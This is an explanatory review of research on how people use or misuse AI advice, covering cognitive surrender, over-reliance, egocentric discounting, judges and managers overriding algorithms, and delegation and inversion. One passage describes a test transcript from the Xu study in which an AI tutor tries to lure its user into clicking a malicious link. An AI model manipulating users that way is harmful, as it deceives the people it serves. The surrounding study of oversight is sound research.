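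In the first experiment, 121 people answered alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. It ran on GPT-4o, an old model, but its age matters little because the researchers controlled its answers through hidden instructions. For each question, they randomly set it to give either the correct answer or the obvious wrong one, with a short explanation either way.

People who answered alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with access to a chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% right when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

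Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, where a person hands over a specific task but keeps thinking, as when using a calculator.

The chatbot's wrong answers did less harm than the 79.8% suggests. People did not always consult the chatbot, so they adopted a wrong answer on about 42% of the questions where it had one to offer (79.8% multiplied by the share of questions on which they consulted it). Their accuracy on those questions was only 14 percentage points lower than that of people working alone, so roughly two thirds of the wrong answers they adopted probably replaced answers that would have been wrong anyway. This makes sense because the chatbot made the same mistake that people tend to make by themselves.

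The confidence ratings are more worrying. People with the chatbot were 77.0% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65.3% for people without it. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not reliably less confident.

### Two suggestions, or a list of subtasks

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do when they step in where an AI is uncertain. They selected the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident from a large set on reading comprehension, science, fact-finding and deception. The main analysis covers 122 of these questions, of which the model got 46 right and 76 wrong.

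Online participants answered questions in one of three conditions. Some worked without the model's help. Others saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. In the third condition, the model split each question into subtasks, about nine on average, and proposed an answer to each. Participants had to answer the subtasks on which the model's confidence was below 0.8, and the model then combined the subtask answers into a final answer.

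| | Alone | With the top two answers | With subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 35.8% |
| Model wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 20.5% |
| All 122 questions | 28.4% | 38.3% | about 26% |

Seeing the top two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right (p = 0.006). Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.213). Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance. They also report that participants adopted one of the model's suggestions 61% of the time when the model was wrong. (Some of these participants still got the question right, because the second suggestion could be correct when the first was not.)

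Over-reliance is a strong word for this result. Unlike the inexperienced aneurysm readers or the chatbot users, participants who saw suggestions on the questions the model got wrong did no worse than people working alone. They gained little, but a model that didn't have the answer probably couldn't have helped them much. The asymmetry between the two gains is also uncertain. They differ by 12 points, but a rough calculation from the published intervals gives a 95% range of about −2 to 26.

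Subtasks avoided the asymmetry only because they produced no significant change in either row. Xu and colleagues suggest that subtasks carried less risk of over-reliance because participants did not see the model's answers directly. However, they describe an interface that showed the model's proposed answer beside every subtask, though not a proposed answer to the whole question. The model also wrote the final answer, so the last column only partly measures human judgement.

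The subtask condition also produced the clearest example of omission. For some questions, participants had to decide whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get its user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini divided the case into ten subtasks on topics such as removing weeds and keeping cats away, and none covered the tutor's behaviour. The final answer to every deception question in this condition was wrong. The way the model divided up the work caused these errors, so they are little evidence of how alert the participants were. But they show that a person can be formally involved in a decision without being asked the question that matters.

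### Why people accept wrong advice

One proposed explanation is that people check less when a system is usually right, because checking takes time and rarely finds an error. If so, a better AI could make its user less careful. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested this with professional recruiters in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Recruiters with a more accurate AI spent less effort on job applications and judged them less accurately than recruiters with a less accurate one.

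People respond to a system's record, but sometimes only slightly. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 if it drew the diagram correctly.

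The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Somebody who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate, and did not mind risk, would have been willing to pay up to $0.45 after one error and $0.25 after five. Bids fell by 6 cents between one error and five, compared with 20 cents under this rule. By the same rule, bids were also too low after one error, though participants may have bid less because they doubted their ability to write instructions for the tool.

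Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to reduce people's willingness to use the tool more, because a tool that fails at easy tasks is harder to predict. The difference was small and not statistically significant ($0.23 compared with $0.25). The experiment measured willingness to use the tool after seeing it fail, so it cannot show whether people would have caught a wrong diagram.

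An AI's good record cannot fully explain why people accept its wrong advice. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the chatbot was wrong about half the time, and people still followed most of its wrong answers. But nobody told them which answers were wrong, and they may already have trusted chatbots from using them elsewhere.

People may also accept wrong advice because of anchoring, in which the first answer they see pulls their judgement towards it, whether or not they trust its source. On some questions, participants missed a correct answer that the model had listed second, and Xu and colleagues see this as a sign of anchoring on the first. But the model had ranked the first answer as more likely, so preferring it was also sensible. Separating anchoring from this sensible preference would require shuffling the order of the answers.

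Anchoring on the AI's answer also doesn't explain why people abandon an answer they have already given. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports the reasons trainee radiologists gave for revising their first assessment after seeing an AI's output. When they changed a rating, they were about equally likely to say that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, that they trusted it more than themselves, or that the reason was something else or unclear. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. Revising a rating because the AI pointed out something overlooked isn't a bias, since the AI is supposed to prompt people to look at the image again.

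Effort may matter too, since accepting an answer is easier than working one out. Xu and colleagues found that suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for example by telling a reader what to look for in a long text. On tedious questions, people seemed to accept a wrong suggestion instead of doing the careful work that would have led to the right answer. This comes from reading a few dozen questions after the fact, so it is more a plausible explanation than a test.

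Shaw and Nave tested effort more directly by setting a 30-second limit in their second experiment. The limit lowered accuracy across the board, but people did not follow more of the wrong advice (72.3% with the limit and 74.6% without). If people accepted wrong advice mainly because they lacked time to check it, they should have accepted more of it under the limit.

In the third experiment, one group earned money for each correct answer and learned after every question whether they had been right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers (92.2% compared with 87.6%). If they had only trusted the chatbot less, they would have followed fewer of its correct answers too, so they must have been judging the individual answers better. Because the same group received both the money and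 the feedback, the effects of the two cannot be separated.

| Third experiment | Alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

However, wrong advice still reduced people's accuracy when they tried harder. Payment and feedback also improved the answers people gave alone, so their accuracy with a wrong chatbot was still 19 points below their unaided accuracy, compared with 12 points in the control group. The increase from 12 to 19 may be chance, because the unaided figures come from one question per person, but there is no sign that the loss shrank.

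Finally, people may accept a wrong answer because they cannot judge it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Someone who doesn't remember the uniform has nothing to check the AI's answer against. The researchers chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer.

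In the first of five experiments, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In the third, which did not pay people for accuracy, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9. People also rarely declined when the AI's answer appeared automatically, so the effect does not depend on people seeking advice.

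Paying people 10 cents for a correct answer and deducting 10 cents for a wrong one raised accuracy among those with AI from 10% to 17%, and they asked for its advice slightly less often. Lack of effort therefore explains part of the problem, but people without AI reached 33% under the same payments.

None of these experiments isolates one mechanism. Experts are better than novices at judging advice, but they are also more confident in themselves, and either difference could make them defer less. Confidence better explains the results for the aneurysm readers, since the inexperienced ones had done just as well as the experienced ones when working alone.

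### When following wrong advice is reasonable

Someone who always follows an adviser that is right 90% of the time will follow wrong advice in one case out of ten. This does not mean that they trust the adviser too much. If a person is right 70% of the time on two-option questions, and the two make their mistakes independently, 100 questions would on average look like this:

| Who is right | Questions |
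|---|---|
| Both | 63 |
| Only the adviser | 27 |
| Only the person | 7 |
| Neither | 3 |

The person and the adviser disagree on 34 questions, and the adviser is right on 27 of them. Unless the person can tell who is right on a particular question, the best policy is to switch to the adviser's answer every time, which gives a score of 90. The person then gives up a right answer on all seven questions where only they were right, so the method of Schemmer and colleagues would record 100% over-reliance, even though the person could not have done better.

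*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* measures automation bias in the traditional way, counting every trainee response that matches the AI's wrong suggestion, even if the trainee would have made the same mistake alone.

In the mammography study, a radiologist who copied every suggestion would have scored 70% on the 40 test mammograms. Weighting the published rates by the number of right and wrong suggestions gives about 62% for the inexperienced radiologists, 64% for the moderately experienced and 71% for the very experienced. The two less experienced groups would have scored higher by following the suggestions more often. Copying suggestions more often would be a poor rule for a clinic, where some errors are much worse than others, but too much trust alone does not explain these results. These radiologists also gave wrong ratings to about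 a fifth of the mammograms that came with a right suggestion.

People with Shaw and Nave's chatbot, which was wrong half the time, averaged about 51% correct overall, compared with 46% for people without it. Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because their AI was usually wrong, people's reluctance to say "I don't know" cannot be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But whether delegation is sensible depends on what people had reason to believe, and the participants did not know that the researchers had chosen the questions to make the AI fail. Some leading models the researchers tried often answered most of the questions correctly. With 10 cents to win or lose, answering is worthwhile for anyone who is more than 50% sure, and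 the average confidence of people with AI was about 74. Given that confidence, they were right to answer. Their confidence was badly misplaced, but because the experiment was designed around the AI's failures, this is weak evidence that people overrate AI in general.

Better evidence of misplaced trust comes from people who could have recognised that the advice was wrong but did not. The inexperienced aneurysm readers gave up correct readings they were able to make alone. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people with money at stake and feedback on their answers rejected twice as much wrong advice as the control group, without rejecting more of the right advice. At least some of the control group could probably have done the same.

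## Rejecting advice that is right

People can also lose accuracy by keeping a wrong answer when the AI has offered the right one. They would do this even if they had no opinion about machines, because they underuse advice from other people too. Logg and colleagues' participants, for example, underused a single stranger's estimate. Psychologists call this tendency to underuse advice egocentric discounting.

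### Why people favour their own first answer

Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger, who described egocentric discounting in 2000, explained that people know the reasons for their own opinions but not for their adviser's. The shopkeeper in the earlier example knows that she expects 400 customers because last week was quiet and the school holidays have started. She doesn't know the reasons for the forecast of 500, so it seems weaker than her own estimate even if better evidence supports it. Jones and colleagues found that a conversation with a language model persuaded people much more than a one-line hint, which fits this explanation, though a good talker can also persuade people of a wrong answer.

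People also overrate their own accuracy. *Knowing About Knowing* connects this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill at a task overestimate how well they do it. Participants who overestimated their own performance tended to rely too little on the AI, although they had more to gain from good advice than they realised.

### The broken-leg argument

People sometimes have a good reason to overrule a model. The best-known example comes from Paul Meehl, whose own review had favoured formulas. Suppose a formula gives a high probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, even if it is usually accurate, because it has no information about the leg.

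This argument is attractive because it doesn't require the person to be a better forecaster than the model overall. It does need three premises:

1. In some cases there is a decisive fact that the model lacks.
2. The person recognises such facts and can tell them from irrelevant ones.
3. The person overrules the model only in those cases.

A person with useful knowledge can still make the result worse by overruling a model too often. In an invented example, a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. The person knows a decisive fact in five of the 20 cases it gets wrong. If she overrules the model only in those five cases, the score rises to 85. But if she also overrules it on a hunch in ten of the other 95 cases, and her hunches are no better than chance, she should expect to lose about eight right answers and correct fewer than two wrong ones. The score then falls to about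 78, below the 80 the model gets alone.

### Radiologists and the patient's history

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested whether professionals have useful information that an AI lacks. They asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients and report the probability of disease. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the X-ray. At other times they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both.

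The AI was an academic model from 2019 that had learned from X-rays alone, so the patient's history was a natural place to look for facts that the AI lacked and that could justify overriding it. For instance, a cloudy patch on an X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, pus from pneumonia is likely, but if there is no cough, cancer becomes more likely.

Seeing the history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4.0%. Their own readings also contained information that the AI's did not. Among X-rays to which the AI gave similar probabilities of disease, radiologists working without the AI gave higher probabilities when disease was present than when it was absent. So the first premise holds here, though 4% is a modest improvement, and few of the facts in the histories can have been as decisive as a broken leg.

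Agarwal and colleagues had five experienced chest specialists assess every patient, and counted a condition as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. Medical records could not supply the correct answers, because many chest conditions have no definitive test and doctors mostly run further tests on patients they already suspect are ill. The specialists' assessments give an answer for every case, whatever the participating radiologist decided, but that answer is expert opinion, not the patient's actual outcome. The specialists had also read the patients' histories, so part of the 4% may come from radiologists agreeing with people who had seen the same notes.

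The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The best possible combination of a radiologist's reading and the AI's would have been more accurate than 86% of them. But on average the radiologists were no more accurate with the AI's probabilities than without them.

They hadn't ignored the AI, since the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18% when they could see it. The study has no override rate, because the AI gave probabilities and not a verdict to accept or reject. The researchers estimated instead how strongly radiologists responded to each source of evidence. The weights were 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.88 for their own, where the correct value for both is 1. (These weights apply to the logarithm of the odds, so they are not comparable with weight on advice.)

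If a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, and the AI has independent evidence that should multiply the odds by eight, she should end up at 67%, but with the estimated weights she ends up at 34%. Only 16% of participants said in a closing survey that they thought the AI was inaccurate, so distrust is not an obvious explanation for the gap.

The radiologists also treated the AI's probability as if it were independent of their own reading, even though both were based on the same X-ray. As a result, they adjusted their assessments too far in some cases and in the wrong direction in others. The AI's help made them more accurate when it was confident that disease was absent, and less accurate when it was uncertain. Telling them to give the AI more weight would therefore make some of their errors worse. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine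 the evidence correctly, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone.

Almost half of the radiologists (48%) improved with the AI's help, but experience and unaided accuracy did not reliably predict which ones. However, Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Daniel Martin in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more, which fits the idea that overconfidence limits the benefit.

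### Outcomes that nobody sees

In the United States, a bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) found that an algorithm could make this decision substantially better than judges did. The judges did not have the algorithm's predictions, so the study cannot show what happens when judges overrule them.

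*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who received an algorithm's advice. In a large mid-Atlantic city, a simple points system used facts such as age and previous arrests to score each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, then recommended release or detention. The judge's report also contained facts that the score left out, such as whether a defendant was homeless or showed signs of mental illness. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges from 2016 to 2020.

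Judges overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% of all recommendations. The algorithm recommended release in about 84% of cases, so in every 100 cases judges jailed about ten people it had recommended releasing and released about nine it had recommended detaining.

It is hard to tell whether these overrides were good decisions. Courts record when a released defendant misses court, but when a judge jails someone the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out what that person would have done. When Angelova and colleagues filled in these missing outcomes with the most optimistic and most pessimistic assumptions possible, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%.

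Kleinberg and colleagues started with defendants whom lenient judges had released, because they knew how these defendants behaved after release. The algorithm then chose which of them to jail until its jailing rate matched that of stricter judges, and the researchers compared its results with those of the stricter judges.

The court assigns cases to judges almost at random, so different judges see similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues used this to estimate what would happen if the algorithm released everyone with a low risk score. In an invented example, one judge releases 80% of these defendants, and 14% of those released then miss court or are arrested. Another judge releases 90%, and the rate is 16%. Extending this trend suggests that a judge who released all of them would see a rate of 18%. The researchers did this for many different score limits, using all the judges.

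The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a strict judge will have fewer released defendants who misbehave even if she is bad at choosing whom to release. A judge scores the same as the algorithm if she follows its ranking of defendants with a stricter cutoff, and worse only if she chooses the wrong people to release.

The method relies on the line extending accurately and on judges caring only about misconduct before trial, the only thing the law allows them to consider. The results were similar with other ways of extending the line, other definitions of misconduct and separate groups of defendants.

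### What the judges' overrides achieved

On average, the overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they used their discretion, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm.

Ten percent of 62 judges is about six people, and the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably, so any description of the successful judges is tentative. But the better judges' decisions were more accurate than those of a second algorithm that imitated them using only the information available to the original algorithm. This suggests that these judges were using relevant facts the original algorithm lacked, as the broken-leg argument requires.

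The less successful judges saw the same kind of report, so they seem to have failed to recognise which facts mattered. They gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predict little, and too little to warning signs noted by court staff, which predict more. After a hearing about a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants. In a survey, they also gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money.

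The two groups of judges overruled the algorithm about equally often, for defendants with similar scores and records. A court could not identify its best judges by counting overrides or years of experience, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

These judges had little chance to discover facts that the algorithm lacked. They usually decided from the written report before the hearing, and the hearing typically lasted less than five minutes, with no questions to the defendant. A doctor who examines a patient learns more than these judges did. Angelova and colleagues mention a study in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they knew more. They also cite a study in which most departures from the guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification.

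### Hiring against the test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, examined managers' overrides of an online hiring test introduced at 15 companies. The companies were hiring for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still choose whom to hire. The main measure of success was how long workers stayed. Half of those whose employment had ended had left within 99 days, often after the companies had paid for weeks of training.

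The test helped predict how long workers would stay. Workers hired after its introduction stayed substantially longer than those hired before. Among workers who had left, greens had stayed 12 days longer than yellows, who had stayed 18 days longer than reds. These differences may understate the test's value, because a manager who hires a yellow or red applicant may have seen something good that the test missed.

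Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired one applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. The test data covered 445 managers and about 91,000 hires. As with the jailed defendants, nobody can see how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, the researchers instead compared the hires of those who made many exceptions with the hires of those who made few.

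Managers who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something important, those workers should have been better. At the companies where the researchers could also measure output per hour, they found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays to get more productive workers.

The number of exceptions is uncertain because the data do not include job offers. A manager whose green applicants all turned the job down appears in the data to have overruled the test. The comparison also fails if managers made exceptions when their green applicants were unusually weak. Hoffman and colleagues tried to limit both problems, but could not rule them out as a randomised experiment would. Their result is also an average, so some managers may have made good exceptions.

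Together with the bail study, this is fairly strong evidence against the third premise. People have information that models lack, but many overrule the model far too often for that information to improve their decisions overall. The national security professionals who discounted all advice may have had the same problem.

### Confident accusations

People might also reject advice because of what accepting it would require them to do. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether written statements were true or false. The statements described events such as an operation or a car accident, and each came with a reason why the writer might have lied, such as a larger insurance payout. Participants also saw a verdict from what they believed was an AI. The verdicts were right about 54% or 89% of the time,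 and participants were told which.

The AI's verdict appeared on a 100-point scale from definitely a lie to definitely true, and participants answered on the same scale. The table shows how many points, on average, their answers moved towards the opposite verdict.

| Accuracy of the AI | AI's verdict "lie" | AI's verdict "truth" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 21.8 | 7.8 | 14.0 |
| 89% | 17.0 | 2.7 | 14.3 |

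Participants resisted the AI much more when it called a statement a lie than when it called one true, and the more confident the accusation, the further they moved from it. This resistance reduced their accuracy, measured as the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher truth rating than a randomly chosen lie, where guessing scores 0.5. The more accurate AI scored 0.90 alone, but people who saw its verdicts scored only 0.76. People who saw the less accurate AI's verdicts scored 0.57, which was not significantly different from that AI's 0.54.

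The finding about confidence is partly a product of the scale. Someone who cautiously halves every verdict's distance from the middle of the scale moves two points when the verdict is four points from the middle, but 22 points when it is 44 points away. She is toning down the confident verdict rather than rejecting it. But halving every distance leaves the statements in the same order, so it could not explain the fall from 0.90 to 0.76. It would also affect verdicts of truth as much as accusations, but when Loconte and colleagues looked at the size of each move regardless of its direction, it grew with the AI's confidence only for accusations.

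### Distrust or the cost of accusing

The table shows that participants resisted accusations of lying about 14 points more than verdicts of truth, whichever AI advised them. Distrust of the AI could explain why they resisted both kinds of verdict about five points more when the AI was the less accurate one, at 54%. It does not explain the 14-point difference, because distrust should apply to both kinds of verdict. That difference probably comes from a reluctance to call people liars.

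Overconfidence may have contributed to the general resistance. Participants compared their own performance with the AI's on a scale from 1 (the AI did better) to 10 (they did better). Those who knew that the AI was 89% accurate gave an average of 5.95, slightly in their own favour, although research has repeatedly found that people detect lies about as well as a coin toss. People who rated themselves higher also moved further from the AI's verdicts (a correlation of 0.34). However, they gave these ratings after the task, so some may have been justifying what they had already done.

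People may be reluctant to accuse for moral reasons, because wrongly calling someone a liar harms them. They may also believe that lies are rare. Loconte and colleagues discuss both the social consequences of accusing and truth-default theory, which holds that people assume honesty because most people are honest most of the time. Someone who thinks lies are rare will doubt an accusation even if making it has no negative consequences.

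The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Participants earned nothing extra for accuracy and were not told that the writers would face any consequences, so any harm they worried about causing was imagined. A simple version of the moral explanation also predicts the wrong pattern. If a false accusation is three times as bad as a missed lie, a person should accuse only when she is more than 75% sure. She would then reject doubtful accusations and accept confident ones, but participants moved furthest from the confident ones. The moral explanation fits the results better if people feel worse about making a strong accusation than a mild one. A good test would vary what happens to the accused while keeping the AI's accuracy the same.

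Evidence from the courts shows more clearly that the personal consequences of a decision can change how people use advice. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, recommending leniency raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%. This is consistent with the recommendation making leniency less risky for the judge, plausibly because a judge who followed official advice can share the blame if a released defendant commits a crime.

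Elections have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, and returned to normal shortly afterwards. Rates of misconduct hardly changed. The judges probably followed the algorithm more because releasing the wrong person had become more dangerous for their careers, not because they briefly trusted it more.

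Fear of blame could therefore explain many of the overrides in the earlier bail study, but it does not easily explain the extra 2.4 points of misconduct. Being equally cautious about every defendant only makes a judge stricter, which the comparison at equal release rates already accounts for. A judge would do worse than the algorithm in that comparison only if she were cautious about the wrong defendants.

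## Deciding which cases to hand over

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that most chest X-rays should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. In this kind of delegation, either the person chooses which cases to hand to the AI, or the AI passes its low-confidence cases to a person. Researchers call the second arrangement inversion.

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) compared the two in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*. The figures below come from the working paper, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*. The published abstract has the same conclusions but no numbers.

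A simple rule for whoever decides is to answer a case only if they know the answer, and otherwise hand it over. Handing over a case they would have got wrong can't lower the score, however bad the other party is. But following the rule takes metaknowledge, the ability to tell which questions one can answer correctly.

Someone who is 60% sure of her answer should hand the case over only if the AI has a better than 60% chance of getting that particular case right, so she needs to estimate the AI's chance of being right as well as her own.

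### One hundred photographs

In August 2018, 449 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, each classified the same 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects. Every photograph came with ten possible answers, each illustrated by 13 example pictures. Workers earned 50 cents plus 5 cents for each correct answer. The AI was GoogLeNet Inception v3, a 2016 image classifier that was among the best of its time but is now very old.

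For 154 of the workers, the screen also had a button that delegated the photograph to the AI. They knew the AI's overall accuracy but did not see its answers. They earned the same 5 cents when the AI was right.

For inversion, the researchers used the score that the classifier gives each of its answers as an estimate of the chance that the answer is right. If the score was below 0.717, the average accuracy of the people who worked alone, the photograph went to a person. The AI therefore handed over the photographs that an average person seemed more likely than the AI to classify correctly.

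| Who decided | People | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 149 | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 154 | 74.0% |
| AI alone | – | 77.0% |
| Inversion | 146 | 87.0% |
| Best possible division of the photographs | – | 89.9% |

People who could delegate cases to the AI scored three points lower than the AI alone. They would have scored higher, and saved most of an hour, by delegating all 100 cases. They scored 2.4 points higher than people who could not delegate, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12).

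Inversion beat the AI alone by 10 points, about 78% of the possible 12.9-point gain. Some of the 146 people were poor classifiers, but only three brought the result below what the AI achieved alone.

The ceiling of 89.9% makes it possible to work out how often the person and the AI were right on the same photographs:

| Who was right | Share of photographs |
|---|---|
| Both | 58.8% |
| Only the AI | 18.2% |
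| Only the person | 12.9% |
| Neither | 10.1% |

These shares are close to those in the invented 100-case example. A person who delegated exactly the photographs she would have got wrong would score 89.9%, as would an AI that handed over exactly the ones it would have got wrong. If both could predict their own errors perfectly, it would make no difference which of them chose what to hand over, but in practice the AI's predictions of its own errors were much more useful than the person's.

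### Where the delegators went wrong

To find out why, Fügener and colleagues sorted the photographs by the share of unaided people who had classified them correctly. On the 59 easier photographs, people delegated sensibly. They handed a photograph over about 18% of the time when 70% of unaided people had classified it correctly, and about 2% of the time when everybody had.

On the 41 harder photographs, this pattern disappeared. People delegated about 17% of the time when almost nobody could classify the photograph, and about 19% of the time when nearly 70% could. If only one person in five can classify a photograph correctly, four in five should delegate it.

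People might have lacked a good rule for delegating, been reluctant to use the AI, or been unable to tell which photographs they were getting wrong. A second experiment, with 453 new workers, was designed to distinguish between these explanations. Everyone rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group could delegate as before. A second group also read a recommended rule, which was to delegate every photograph unless their certainty was 4. For the third group, the software applied the rule automatically.

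| Group | Photographs delegated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free to delegate | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

Explaining the rule more than doubled delegation but raised accuracy by only about two points, which could be chance (p = 0.21). Enforcing it raised accuracy by 2.7 points (p = 0.048). Neither group did reliably better or worse than the AI alone, which was 77.0% accurate.

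The lack of a rule for delegating explains why people delegated so little, but not why they gained so little from delegating more. Reluctance doesn't explain the small gain well either, because people who were free to ignore the rule delegated as often as people who had no choice, and people in all three groups handed over more of the photographs they felt unsure about.

The problem was people's sense of certainty. Their average certainty rose steeply with their accuracy on the easier photographs, but had no detectable relationship with it on the harder ones, where they still rated their certainty at about 2.8 out of 4. Someone who mistakes one breed of dog for a similar one, for example, may feel quite sure.

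### Feedback did not help

In *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI*, an earlier version of the paper, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) tested whether feedback helps people who misjudge their own answers. Half of the 604 participants were told after each of the first 50 photographs whether they had been right. On the next 50, they were no more accurate than people without feedback, and they delegated about as often (20% compared with 19%).

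The later working paper replaces that experiment with a different feedback experiment, run with 289 people in February 2021. Participants in the feedback group saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one after every photograph. Accuracy was 54.4% with feedback and 53.4% without, and both groups delegated about 12% of the photographs.

This newer experiment is a weaker test than it looks, because its workers may not have read the feedback. They did far worse than the 2018 workers, which Fügener and colleagues attribute to careless work during the pandemic. The 2019 experiment doesn't have this problem, since people without the button scored a normal 71%. Together the two experiments are decent evidence that an hour of feedback doesn't teach people which photographs they can classify, but they provide little evidence about the effect of years of feedback on a job.

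### Metaknowledge or aversion

Fügener and colleagues conclude that the problem was people's lack of metaknowledge, not algorithm aversion. Other evidence also suggests that people do not underrate AI. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people who had received no feedback expected an AI to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12 in a trivia quiz, and another person to beat them by only 0.8.

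The conclusion seems right overall, but people showed some signs of reluctance to delegate. When the software delegated automatically, they reported more certainty about hard photographs (about 3.2 out of 4, compared with 2.8 in the group that was free to delegate). Fügener and colleagues suggest that some of them overstated their certainty to avoid handing the photographs over. That is a way of avoiding the AI, but it need not be distrust, since people may prefer to do the job themselves.

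Metaknowledge alone also doesn't easily explain how the 2021 workers behaved. At least half of them delegated no more than one photograph in 100. They were right only about half the time, and delegating every photograph would have earned them over a dollar more for less work.

The other qualification is that people had some metaknowledge. In the group that was free to delegate, accuracy on the photographs they kept rose with every step in certainty:

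| Certainty | Accuracy on photographs people kept |
|---|---|
| 1 | 43% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 3 | 68% |
| 4 | 87% |

This is consistent with the flat line for hard photographs. People tended to be more certain about easy photographs than hard ones, but among the hard ones, their certainty didn't predict which they would get right.

Their choices were also better than random ones. The AI was only about five points more accurate than people, so delegating 13% of the photographs at random would have added less than one point. People who delegated that share in the second experiment scored about three points more than the unaided people in the first. (Comparing two separate experiments is rough, but they used the same photographs and the same kind of workers.)

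The table also shows why the taught rule didn't achieve more. People were taught to keep the photographs they felt completely certain about, but they were wrong on 13% of these. They were also taught to hand over the photographs at level 3, although they were right on 68% of them and the AI will have got some wrong.

The published abstract's claim that people "did not benefit from delegation to the AI" is a little too strong. Three of the experiments compared people who could delegate with people who couldn't, and those who could were more accurate each time, by 2.4 points (p = 0.12), 5.4 points in the 2019 feedback experiment (p < 0.01), and 3.1 points with blurred photographs (p = 0.09). Delegation probably helps people a bit, but not enough to make them more accurate than the AI.

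### What inversion depends on

The score of 87.0% for inversion is hypothetical. The people in that group classified all 100 photographs without any AI, and the researchers later calculated what the score would have been if only some of their answers had counted.

People in a real system would see only the photographs that the AI found difficult. Fügener and colleagues think this could make work more interesting, because the machine takes the routine cases. It could also be exhausting to get nothing but hard cases, and people might lose the practice that easy ones give them. The experiment can't settle this. One point in its favour is that people in a real system would also answer without seeing the AI's guess, and so keep the independent judgement that makes them useful. (The same team reported in 2021 that people who receive an AI's advice become more alike.)

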